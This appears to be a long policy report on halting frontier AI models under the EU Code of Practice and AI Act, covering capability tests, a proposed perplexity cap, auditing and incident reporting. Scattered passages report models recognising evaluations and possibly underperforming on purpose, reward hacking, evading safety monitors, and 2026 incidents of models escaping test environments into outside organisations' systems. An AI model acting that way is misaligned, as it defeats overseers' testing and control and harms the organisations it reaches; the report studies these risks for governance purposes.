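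If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, Measure 4.2 calls for the developer to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The developer may proceed once it finds in that assessment that the risk is acceptable. The Code therefore has a condition for restarting, which most halting rules lack, but that condition depends on the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk.

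The promise covers development as well as release, so it can require a developer to pause training. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before release and on certain later occasions. During training, a developer can run lighter tests at points it chooses and do a fuller assessment if they reveal a problem. A pause in training therefore depends on the lighter tests detecting the danger.

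Unlike the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Measure 4.2 has no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead without safeguards. A developer could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but it would then have to explain to the AI Office why a competitor's lack of safeguards makes its own model's risk acceptable.

### One model, three decisions

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a sample framework based largely on the Code. The example below is simpler, and its numbers are invented.

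Company A tests for cyber offence with 100 simulated attacks on business networks, which the model must carry out alone and with its safeguards switched off. Its framework has four tiers:

| Attacks completed | Tier | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | Ordinary monitoring |
| 20 to 59 | 2 | A filter against hacking requests |
| 60 to 89 | 3 | Safeguards that hold expert testers to fewer than 10 completed attacks |
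| 90 or more | 4 | No release |

A new model completes 50 attacks. Company A's testers have underestimated earlier models, so the company adds a margin of 15 and treats the result as 65. That puts the model in tier 3, although its measured score is in tier 2.

Company A now switches the safeguards on and asks expert testers to get around them. The testers complete 22 attacks, which is over the limit of 10 even before any margin is added, so the risk is not acceptable and Company A withholds the model. It adds a second filter and gives only vetted security firms access to the most useful hacking functions. In a new round, testers with ordinary access complete four attacks. Adding a margin of five for this test gives nine, which is under the limit. Company A also checks the risks from the security firms' access and the model's other risks, finds them acceptable, and releases the model.

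By the release date, Company A must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the margins were, how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The full report can come up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay. The Code does not require the Office to approve either version before the release.

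Company A must also state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, such as somebody publishing a reliable way around the filters. If that happens, the company has to update its report and assess the risk again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model that passed on release. If it had never released the model, it would not have had to give the AI Office a Model Report. The Office may therefore learn least about the models that developers consider too dangerous to release.

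Suppose two other signatories, Company B and Company C, have equally capable models and the same kind of framework, but Company B starts tier 3 at 80 attacks and Company C uses a smaller margin.

| Company | Score | Margin | Score with margin | Tier 3 starts at | Decision after the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 65 | 60 | Withhold until safeguards pass |
| B | 50 | 15 | 65 | 80 | Release with one filter |
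| C | 50 | 5 | 55 | 60 | Release with one filter |

All three companies could be complying with the Code. Companies A and C have identical tiers but reach opposite decisions, so developers would need a common margin and a common test, as well as a common scale, to agree.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring each company to justify its tiers and margins as "appropriate". Frameworks must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. If most developers started tier 3 at 60, Company B would have some difficulty defending 80. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make them apply the Code consistently. Over time, this could make companies' tiers converge, though not necessarily at a safe level.

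### Whether companies are marking their own work

CSET acknowledges that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that commercial interests can make them less cautious. It replies that a developer must set its criteria beforehand, so it can't relax them when a valuable model is ready for release.

The reply is too strong, because a developer may change its limits by updating its framework. It must give the update a new version number and a date, explain how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Anthropic removed its threshold for automating entry-level research, and the Office could question a change like that if it appeared in a framework under the Code.

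The public often could not do the same. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can tell a cautious tier from a lax one. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter urged the Commission to enlarge the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

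Even with enough staff, the Office has no official figure to judge a developer's limit against. It can compare the limit with those of other developers, or ask whether the developer's reasons support it. This check is weaker than the one aviation regulators have, but stronger than a published promise that a company can reinterpret by itself, as OpenAI could during its pauses in 2026.

### What signing changes

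The binding duty remains Article 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) says signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods bring. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity". If so, the Commission can rebut it, because the Code's objectives state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (*Code of Practice*, a copy published by Zacherl, 2025, one of the Code's vice-chairs). A company could therefore apply its own tiers faithfully and still break the law if those tiers left too much risk.

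A signatory that ignored its own tiers would be in a worse position. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it does not automatically breach the Act. But the company would have lost its easiest way of showing compliance, and would have told the regulator in writing that it considered such a risk unacceptable. It must also keep records of its key decisions about systemic risk and hand them over on request. If Company A had released its model after the testers completed 22 attacks, the AI Office could have built a case largely from the company's own documents.

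Euronews (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect yet for many of the other signatories, since it applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it.

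xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but it has made the same promises about halting as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions would probably not satisfy Measure 4.1 by itself, because the Code requires tiers based on what a model can do, not on what it refuses.

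Meta refused to sign the Code and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews. Meta is still subject to the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show compliance by other appropriate methods, and that the Commission can enforce the Act's duties whether or not a developer has signed. CSET expects the Code to indicate how thorough those other methods should be.

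Meta therefore doesn't have to write tiers in the form the Code requires, or promise the AI Office that it will stop at one. It could offer its own framework as evidence, including the rule that it will stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The Office can start by checking whether a signatory kept to its own limit, but with Meta it would have to decide whether the rule itself meets Article 55.

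## How anyone can tell that a model has crossed a line

To find out whether a model has reached a limit, developers mostly rely on capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. These tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it isn't, and the gap has widened as models have improved. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on a single score that involves no dangerous tasks. The score is easy to compute, but it leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

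### From a feared attack to a test score

No developer can test directly whether its model would lead to a biological attack, so testers work in stages, starting with a threat model. This describes who might attack, what they would have to do and which step stops most of them today. If the threat model leaves out a kind of attacker, the tests won't cover it. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools.

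Testers then need a harmless stand-in for the dangerous step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading developers, describes a demanding version called a threat simulation. Novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A written virology exam would be far cheaper, but a model can answer correctly without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory.

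Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the term for gains from better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). A model that fails at the first prompt may succeed with a code interpreter and ten attempts, which a determined attacker would give it. Finally, the testers compare the result with a cut-off and allow a safety margin for what they may have missed.

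This comparison may not show whether a model has crossed the line. Suppose the cut-off is a rise of 30 percentage points in the novices' success rate. Four of 20 novices succeed without the model (20 per cent), and nine of 20 succeed with it (45 per cent). The rise is 25 points, below the cut-off, so the model passes. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -3 to +53 points. The model may not help novices at all, or it may be far over the cut-off. To narrow the margin of error from 28 points to 5, the developer would need more than 600 people in each group.

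A safety margin of ten points would lower the effective cut-off to 20, and the model would fail. That is the cautious result, but the developer would learn nothing more about the model, and many harmless models would fail the same trial by chance.

### Where tests go wrong

A test stops being informative once every leading model does well on it, because two models with scores near the ceiling may still differ greatly in what they can do. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

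Failing an easier version of a dangerous task is good evidence that a model can't do the real one, but passing shows only that the developer needs a harder test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the leading developers justify releasing a model partly by an upper bound on its risk, and raises the concern that the tests behind those bounds are running out. The post suggests using unsolved problems, which would have no fixed ceiling. However, a model's success at solving open mathematics problems would reveal little about how much it helps a novice poisoner.

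In 2026, METR could not reliably measure what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do because it had run out of tasks that were long enough, according to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*.

Anthropic's own evaluation of that model used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index places models and tests on the same scale. A model that solves nearly everything on an easy test and half of a hard one scores close to the hard test's level. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and new tests can replace saturated ones, but the index still needs some tests that the best models fail. It also measures general ability, so it can't replace a biological or cyber test.

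Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a second team in the invented trial gives the novices better tools and 13 of 20 succeed. The rise is now 45 points, well over the cut-off, though the model hasn't changed. A developer eager to release a model has little commercial reason to give testers those better tools.

Teams also get different results because they have different access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had been given only the shallowest access to that model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Testers who face the filters measure the product as sold, while testers who can turn them down or off measure something closer to what a person would have after stealing the model's weights or getting around the filters.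 A regulator that received both results without knowing about the difference in access might think the testers disagreed about the model.

Models can also recognise a test. Developers and researchers have found models remarking, in the reasoning they write before an answer, that a task looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Such a model may behave better than it would with a real user. It could also do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which is the bigger worry for a capability threshold. Testers can look for signs of this in the written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers can also train the model on the task itself, which makes an ability harder to hide. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects this awareness to increase and today's main methods of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well.

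Open Philanthropy, which funds AI-safety research, warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected of them. Since then, models have improved faster than the tests, and some of the clearest evidence of danger in 2026 came from real incidents.

### When a test cannot rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. It hadn't shown that the model needed them, but acted because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, since doubt leads to more protection. It works well for safeguards such as filters, because an unnecessary filter uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, but the model stays on the market.

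The same kind of doubt has since arisen about other thresholds, such as Anthropic's for automated research and OpenAI's for cyberattacks. Doubt alone was enough for OpenAI to pause the less secure work on Astra, but neither company treated it as a reason to stop everything.

Whether regulators should act on uncertain evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the harm from leaving such a model alone, and *C* the harm from acting against a model that is under it. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 - *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

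Suppose that *H* is 100, and that the loss is 1 from an unnecessary filter and 50 from an unnecessary withdrawal from the market. The filter is worthwhile if the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds about 1 per cent, but withdrawal requires a chance above 33 per cent. A regulator who puts the chance at 10 per cent should demand the filter and leave the model on sale. If the harm is a pandemic and *H* is 10,000, a 0.5 per cent chance is enough to justify withdrawal. These figures are invented and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the strength of evidence required should clearly depend on the measure and the harm.

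"Cannot rule out" is also a very low bar. If a model fails all 30 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent at the usual confidence level, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can retry at will. Once the tests are saturated, nobody can rule out danger for any new leading model, so a rule that required a halt in such cases would stop all new leading models, however dangerous they actually were. Some people would welcome that, but it would be a general ban on stronger models, and lawmakers should debate it as such rather than adopt it by accident.

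A regulator could instead order a halt on release for a fixed number of weeks while the developer runs a stronger test that both have agreed on. A short halt would make *C* much smaller, so weaker evidence would justify it. Somebody would still have to decide whether to allow the release when the halt ends.

### One score for every developer

Pachocki's proposal would avoid many of these difficulties by measuring something more basic than dangerous skills. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. For each token in that text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it and removes the minus sign. The score is the average over the whole text.

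Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a line of computer code probabilities of 50, 25 and 40 per cent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, 1.00, is the model's score. A better model that gave the same tokens 60, 40 and 50 per cent would score 0.71. To predict code well, a model has to work out what the program is meant to do, so this simple score can track intelligence. Researchers have also found that models that predict text better tend to have higher average scores on ordinary tests.

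OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and from GPT-3.5 onwards it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table lists the figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) took from the essay. The last column converts each figure into the probability per token that would give the same score, assuming natural logarithms.

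| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

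Halting here would mean pausing the training of stronger models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in their own call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

A developer can measure the score during pretraining and stop at the limit, whereas a threat simulation needs a model that is ready to use. The score doesn't depend on clever prompts, and measuring it requires no novices or pathogens. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, and this difference is becoming important. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Those models would not have reached the threshold in the rescinded American order.

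But the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. Developers may not have long to agree on one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have needed almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old pace, but would need about five months at the new one.

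That acceleration might be exaggerated. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI concedes that it has only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, and thinks the score is useful but incomplete.

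### Whose text, and whose tokens

Two developers can't compare their scores directly, because each model splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the values for the whole text total 91 for both models, the first scores 0.91 and the second 0.70. The second then appears to have reached Pachocki's range, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

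In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection on the day the essay appeared, noting that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy, and they are right about the arithmetic. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes an adjustment that starts from the total for the whole text, which can then be divided by the same number of tokens for every model. In the example, both models would score 0.91.

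The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI tests on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts. The set would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly good score.

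Under a cap, though, developers would want a *worse* score for the same ability. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text or a different training objective, might pass as ordinary engineering choices.

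Even without cheating, a better score doesn't always mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the less accurate of two models can get the better score if it is more confident. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 55 per cent. It scores 0.60. Another model gives the correct token 99 per cent nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it ranks a wrong token first and gives the correct one 5 per cent. It scores 0.31, which is much better.

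### What a cap on pretraining would miss

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has a more serious objection. Log-perplexity depends only on pretraining, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. Faisal reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
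|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A threshold for halting models needs an upper bound, so loss has the same weakness as saturated tests.

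A cap could also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this shift and warns, in a passage quoted by The Rupture Brief, that it "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward in ways its developer never intended. A cap meant to give researchers more time for safety work might therefore leave them with less predictable models to study.

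In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, Ivanov studied models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same log-perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the leading open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If this held for the most advanced closed models, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, since developers under a cap would put far more effort into the methods still open to them.

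Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap were lifted, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities might jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on such methods too, but they still support a cap as a start. They argue that even a temporary delay has value, and that developers could improve a weak common standard later. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the cap as proof that the models under it are safe.

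Kaplan didn't reject common measures either, and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate" on them. He judges a metric by whether it helps prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. According to Faisal, he proposes three measures instead of a single cap: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than log-perplexity does, but they have the same problems as ordinary evaluations. A model might recognise that it is being tested for evading monitors. The capability score is also hard to share, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own private tests, and *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the notes on the index, says that Anthropic's results aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

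### Who can check the result

The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in Altman and Brockman's essay, and Larsen and colleagues found no adjudicator in Pachocki's. Without any such outside check, each developer would measure its own model on its own text and announce whether it had to stop.

Outsiders can calculate the score if they have enough access to the model. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a guide to the institute's free testing software, explains how to compute it from the probabilities a model gives to each token. Anyone with the right hardware can do this for a model with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the developer has to provide the probabilities. It would also have to provide the model as it was after pretraining, because customers only see the version that has gone through the later stages of training.

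Detecting cheating takes much more. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company deliberately hid. Kaplan also wants outside auditors, who would work at the AI companies and check figures on models that nobody else can use.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for such work. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more private information and look at the whole company, and they recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest. An auditor today could therefore confirm that a developer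 had calculated its score correctly, but couldn't be sure that the developer hadn't set up the model or the test to produce that score.

Government institutes have no commercial reason to pass a model, but like private and non-profit testers, they often depend on the developer for access. Anthropic let both Epoch and METR test Claude Mythos Preview before its release. But Brundage and colleagues find that developers in general can substantially influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what testers may publish. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and that each finding expire when its assumptions are no longer true.

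The AI Office is in a stronger legal position, since the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If two testers disagreed, the Office could give both the same access and have them repeat each other's work. But the experts who drafted the Code of Practice were worried about staffing in the unit that would run such a test, so the Office may have to hire from the small pool of specialists who already work with developers. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction.

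## How the EU can order a model off the market, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

The European Commission can order a developer to take a general-purpose model off the EU market, but the AI Act sets no measurable threshold at which the Commission must do so. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. By 6 December the Commission had not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model, but it had asked developers for information after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover a model still in testing.

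### The steps towards a recall

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. A national regulator concerned about a model can ask the Commission to step in but can't use these powers itself. The Act sets out several enforcement steps, each with its own legal test.

| Step | What happens | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
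| Alert (Article 90) | The Act's scientific panel warns the AI Office | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission demands documents and answers | "Necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office or outside experts test the model | The information is "insufficient", or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
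| Mitigation (Article 93) | The Commission requires safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The developer limits or ends supply | "Necessary and appropriate" |

None of these tests sets a numerical threshold. Suppose independent experts find that a model with its safeguards on completes 40 of 100 simulated attacks on power companies. One official could call that a serious and substantiated concern, and another could object that the simulated companies had weak defences. The Act's wording would not settle the disagreement. The closest thing to an agreed figure is whatever limit the developer has set in its own acceptance criteria under the Code of Practice.

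The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs a simple majority of members under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so 31 experts would have to agree. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires them to give facts and reasons, but a suspicion is enough. This low bar is sensible because an alert doesn't stop anything and only allows the Commission to investigate, without obliging it to.

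The Commission can also start investigating a model without an alert. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also demand access to the source code.

Article 93 in the European Commission edition lets the Commission require a developer to add safeguards, limit a model's supply, and meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54. Those duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.

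The list of duties leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a developer that neglects these duties, but it can require safeguards only after carrying out an evaluation that raises serious concern. A recall has no such condition, so the text, read literally, requires more evidence to order a better filter than to take the model off the market. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably not accept that reading, and the Commission would be wise to evaluate a model before recalling it.

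Even after a recall, the developer could go on selling the model in America and training its successor. The power to restrict a model covers its supply, whether paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. Article 93 also has no rule on when a withdrawn model may return to the market.

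### Talks, commitments and fines

In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office had already been holding such talks for a year when enforcement began.

The Act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before the Commission requests information, access or a measure. The Office doesn't have to start one, so a developer can't delay a recall by insisting on more talks.

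During the dialogue that precedes a measure, a developer can offer commitments. For example, a developer whose model had broken out of a test environment might promise to keep it offline until an outside team had checked the new barriers. The Commission could make that promise binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

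Such a deal could work well, because the company would know exactly what it had to fix. But the terms would come from a negotiation with one company, and the next developer might get different ones, so a series of deals would not necessarily produce a common threshold.

Although Article 93 speaks of requests, a developer can't safely ignore one. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher of the two once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

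- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- withholds information, or supplies information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading
- refuses access for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent of turnover, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts the 3 per cent maximum at more than €9 billion. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company, because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover rises from €2 billion to €20 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million, or 0.3 per cent of current turnover.

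Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. It must also consider any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a developer refused to add safeguards and contested the fine, judges might be the first to decide how serious a "serious and substantiated concern" must be.

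Developers also have procedural rights before the Commission imposes a measure. A recital in Springlex (2024) gives them the rights set out in an older EU law on market surveillance. That law normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can skip this when the matter is urgent. The Commission could therefore act within days in an emergency, if it was ready to defend the decision afterwards.

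### When an incident should raise the alarm

An incident can give a regulator evidence that an evaluation can't, because the model has done what people feared. But the evidence comes late, and the regulator may never see it unless somebody reports it. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but under Articles 90 to 93 an incident doesn't automatically lead to an evaluation or a halt.

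*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) examined which incidents such reporting rules would catch. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing law excludes the area, as it may for military uses. Some events then qualify immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leak, or a developer loses control of its model.

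For everything else, the assessors look for earlier incidents with the same cause and rate the harm on a five-level scale. They also ask whether several countries would be needed to contain the incident, whether it has done irreversible damage with cross-border effects, and whether it was a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. They found that five warranted international coordination and two warranted an alert, and they excluded the other three. One of the five was a campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. They excluded an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

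More useful than the scores is what the exercise revealed about existing rules, including the AI Act's. Gomez and colleagues found four features of their design that make them miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A developer may see its model help somebody with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next.
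- **Judging events singly.** At the peak of one incident, users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, but the millions of images together rate 4 or 5.
- **Legal terms that nobody can test.** The Act covers "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no measure of seriousness to look for in their data. California's law has clear figures, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would miss a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.
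- **Treating lasting conditions as events.** OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That situation has no start or end, so a rule designed for events would either apply permanently or never.

For lasting conditions, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which issue an alert when fraud losses rise above their normal level by a set percentage. If the normal figure were 500,000 users and the tolerance 20 per cent, a rise to 600,000 would trigger a report. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI tracks mental-health risk factors, while Anthropic has studied how often conversations could leave people "disempowered", and these measures overlap only partly.

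The eight criteria borrow from older warning systems for disease outbreaks and for technology failures at banks and other financial firms.

| | Disease outbreaks (World Health Organization) | Technology failures in finance (EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Serious incidents (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that spreads between people | Set sizes, such as over 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, over 24 hours, two or more EU countries, or over €100,000 | Harm in one of four categories, without figures |
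| When the duty to report begins | At the first case | When the disruption is large enough | Usually after harm has occurred |
| Related events | No need to combine them | Firms must combine those with the same root cause | No working rule for combining them |

Finance can use numerical thresholds because a bank can count its clients and time its outages. For a model that escapes its developer's control, the outbreak rules are a better guide. A model that escaped and spent an hour inside one small company's network would probably fall below every financial threshold, but the escape would matter even if it did little damage. A smallpox rule needs a reliable way to recognise smallpox, and regulators would have to define loss of control just as clearly.

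Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team that wrote the criteria also judged the cases. Two of the five top ratings, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, depended heavily on judgement, because under the scale's quantified descriptions neither incident reached level 4 in any category. The criteria were meant for deciding when countries should work together, not when to halt a model. A halt should require stronger evidence, because a needless recall does far more harm than a needless report.

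Gomez and colleagues also warn that developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least reason to report it. The AI Office encountered such a case before it had any enforcement powers.

### What the Commission did after August

In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a report that the Act required.

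OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in July and later published a technical report on it. Anthropic said that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test.

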